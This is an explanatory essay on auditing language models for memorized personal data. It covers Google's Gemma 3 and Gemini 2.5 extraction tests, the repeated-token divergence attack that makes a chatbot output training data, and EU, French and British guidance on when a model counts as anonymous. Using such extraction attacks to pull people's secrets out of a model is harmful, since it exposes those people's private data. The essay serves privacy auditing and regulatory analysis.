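The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describe the extraction test that Google later ran on VaultGemma. The test uses 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, and an output counts as approximately memorized if up to five tokens are changed, added or missing. The Gemini Team sampled more than 700,000 documents, while the Gemma Team says only that it sampled a large portion of the data.

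Both teams found much lower memorization rates than in Google's earlier models. The Gemini Team had improved the filtering and deduplication of its training data, which may explain part of the drop. The three largest Gemma 3 models had similar rates, and the smallest had a lower one.

The Gemma 3 models memorized about 24 passages approximately for every one they memorized exactly, so an audit that counted only exact copies would have missed about 96% of the matches. A near-copy can still contain an identity number with every digit correct, although the Gemini Team calls approximate memorization less severe.

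Google's Gemma Team cites a similar audit in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models.

### What "below our detection thresholds" means

Both teams then searched the memorized passages for personal information with a Google tool that detects many types of sensitive data. The tool ignores context and often raises false alarms, so the teams expected it to overestimate the amount. It found none in the memorized output of any Gemma 3 or Gemini 2.x model. The Gemini Team concludes that the rate of personal data in this output is low and "below our detection thresholds".

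The model could still leak, but too rarely for this test to detect. The team gives no figure for that threshold, but it can be estimated from the sample size. If the 700,000 documents were a random sample of the training data, the rule of three puts the share that leaks recognizable personal information in this test below about 4 in a million. The test would miss a leak affecting one document in a million about half the time.

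Most of the 700,000 passages probably contained no personal information. If 1% did, the test tried to extract personal information only 7,000 times, and the upper bound on the share of such passages that leak is about 0.04%, or one in 2,300. The report's memorization section does not give the number of passages with personal information, so readers can't calculate the actual bound.

The tool also searched only output that counted as memorized. Suppose a model completes the payroll email with all nine digits correct but then adds ten words that were not in the original. The output differs from the original by more than five tokens, so the tool does not search it.

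Even a perfect search for "personally identifiable information" might not satisfy a regulator. The ICO, the British data protection authority, warns in *Tackling misconceptions* that many developers look for this information, although the law covers the broader category of personal data.

The Gemini Team also tried the attack that Nasr and colleagues had used on ChatGPT, in which a long run of repeated tokens can make a chatbot abandon its normal behavior and output training data. The team sent 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 tokens. The Gemini 2.5 models abandoned their normal behavior about 59% of the time, and about 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data. If that percentage refers to whole outputs, only four or five of about 2,200 matched. The matches were often boilerplate code or web content, but there were too few to show what else a longer attack would extract.

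These tests support the claim that one procedure did not extract personal information from the sampled documents. If the sample was random, they also put an upper bound on the share of documents from which that procedure would extract it. They don't show that other attacks would fail.

### The European standard

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. A developer who can show that a model is anonymous therefore doesn't have to treat the model itself as personal data. *Opinion 28/2024* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, explains how to judge such claims.

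For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone extracts training subjects' personal data directly from it, or obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant. This applies to every person whose data the developer used, and to all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given cost, time, available technology and what else an attacker might know. A public model may need more testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

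This is close to the claim that no attack in a defined class succeeds, where the class is every attack people are reasonably likely to try. It is stricter than a limit on the extractable share, because a low average can still leave one person exposed, but weaker than the claim that no one can extract anything, because it ignores far-fetched attacks. The writing assistant with a hidden key would still fail this test, because the developer has the key and the developer's own means of extraction count.

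Legally, whether a model is anonymous depends on whether anyone can get personal data out of it, not on whether it literally contains a copy of its training data. The Gemma Team says that its models contain no such copy, but that they memorize attributes of the data from which they can sometimes generate it. The EDPB says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in a different mathematical form.

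The EDPB tells authorities that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks", so they should also examine how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether it used differential privacy, and whether code reviews confirm that it built the model as planned.

The EDPB would ideally like a developer's documentation to include:

- the attackers the developer considered and the risks it identified
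- the protective measures for each source of training data
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, and its effect on the model
- estimates of how likely re-identification is under current attacks
- who tested the model, when, how and how extensively, and what they found
- the remaining risks, as explained to the organizations that use the model

If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. But the list does not include a confidence level, the tests' statistical power or a result on a system known to leak. The opinion gives no number for an "insignificant" likelihood, so two authorities could judge the same audit differently.

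### French and British guidance

In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the French authority CNIL turned the opinion into a procedure. A developer first looks for signs that a model may have memorized personal data, such as names in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters, or fine-tuning on personal data. In most cases, the developer must then attack the model. The CNIL warns that a quick test with a few specific prompts can prove memorization but can't rule it out, and that a model may resist one attack but not another.

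The developer should start with easy attacks and move on to harder ones. When an attack succeeds, the developer may stop and treat every type of training data as equally easy to extract, or continue in order to learn which types are at risk. For example, suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical reports and finds that simple queries extract personal data from the public text used in its earlier training. Unless the hospital runs harder attacks, it has to assume that simple queries would extract the medical reports too. If an attack fails, a developer who wants to call the model anonymous has to continue until it has tried all the attacks that people are reasonably likely to use.

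The CNIL also accepts that a properly conducted audit can turn out to be wrong. A developer may escape liability if someone later extracts personal data using an unforeseeable advance in attacks, provided its analysis was sufficient and well documented and it responds correctly. The CNIL recommends rechecking the analysis regularly as attacks improve. It is working with three partners, including France's cybersecurity agency, on shared software for privacy tests, described in CNIL's *PANAME*. Standard tests would make results easier to compare, but could encourage developers to prepare only for those tests.

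In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells developers who supply models to others to assess whether those models contain personal data or could reveal it under attack. The ICO considers membership inference more serious when the training data comes from a vulnerable group, such as patients with HIV. In *Tackling misconceptions*, it responds to developers who argue that their models don't "store" personal data by saying that models may hold the data in a retrievable form, but that researchers still need to find out when and how this happens.

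In May 2026, the ICO (2026) was still developing a code of practice for AI. On October 8, it published expectations for developers on five topics, including "models and personal data". In *Mind the gap*, the lawyer Alex Jameson finds that British and EU guidance broadly agree but differ in practical detail and in the documentation they require. The ICO also announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

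### Is an "insignificant" risk too much to ask?

If an authority defined "insignificant" as a chance below one in a million for each person, showing this by sampling would take about three million failed extraction attempts for each secret and prompt. No auditor can test every prompt and method that an attacker might reasonably use. By this argument, even a careful developer could not meet the standard with tests alone.

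The law firm Clyde & Co reads the EDPB's opinion strictly. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025), a higher likelihood of identification for one public figure could mean that the whole model is not anonymous. A weaker standard would leave some people exposed, because average leakage can be low even when a few people's secrets leak completely.

A similar dispute arose when the ICO asked how people could exercise their rights over data in a trained model. *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that developers and industry groups mostly argued that retraining a model to remove one person's data was impractical, and favored filtering its output instead. Civil society groups replied that a model is unlawful if its developer can't uphold people's rights, and that users can bypass filters. The ICO said that filters may not be sufficient because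 the data stays in the model. The CNIL accepts that filters and other restrictions can take the use of a system outside the GDPR, but only after the developer has tested the complete system by attacking it.

Testing has limits, but removing secrets from the data and training with differential privacy also count as evidence that a model is anonymous. Differential privacy can give each person a proven limit on leakage if the privacy unit covers all of that person's data. A developer who still can't show that a model is anonymous doesn't automatically have to withdraw it, but the GDPR then applies to the model. The developer must have a legal basis for using the data, keep the model secure and respect people's rights, which is reasonable when nobody can tell whose secrets the model would reveal.

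### What an audit report should contain

Neither Google's tests nor the official documentation lists give readers everything they need to judge a null result. The table compares what an audit report should state with what the memorization section of *Gemini 2.5* states.

| What a report should state | What *Gemini 2.5* states |
|---|---|
| Population: which secrets the audit covers, how many there are and how the auditor drew the sample | More than 700,000 documents from different sources, but not how many contained personal information |
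| Procedure: model version, prompts, sampling method and what counts as a leak | 50-token prompts and the rule for matches, but not the sampling method |
| Query budget: number of attempts per secret | 3,750 prompts for the repeated-token attack, but no number of attempts per passage for the main test |
| Controls: results on similar text that the model never trained on | Not stated |
| Power: how often the test would detect a leak of a given size | Not stated |
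| Positive control: results on a system known to leak | Higher memorization rates in earlier Google models |

Earlier Gemini models are a weaker positive control for the most sensitive data, because the search found no high-severity personal information in them either. Their results therefore don't show that the complete procedure would catch such a leak.

Suppose the company with the writing assistant hires an outside auditor who can only type prompts. The archive contains 20,000 different identity numbers, and the auditor draws 1,000 of them at random. For each number, the auditor gives the released model the 50 tokens that precede it in the archive and samples 100,000 replies. A reply counts as a leak if it contains all nine digits in any format. The auditor finds no leaks.

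The report should also give the audit's power, which is about 86% for a number that the model generates with probability 1 in 51,000. Allowing for missed leaks raises the upper bound on the share of numbers that leak at least that easily from 0.3% to about 0.35%, or 70 of the 20,000.

As a negative control, the auditor could run the same prompts on a model that was never trained on the archive, to learn how often the right digits appear by chance. As a positive control, the auditor could run the procedure on a model trained with 20 payroll canaries, repeated different numbers of times. If it recovered 18 of those repeated 100 times but none of those that appeared once, readers would know that the null result is weak evidence about numbers that occur only once in the archive. The employee in the payroll example would also know there was only a one in 20 chance that the auditor had tested their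 number.
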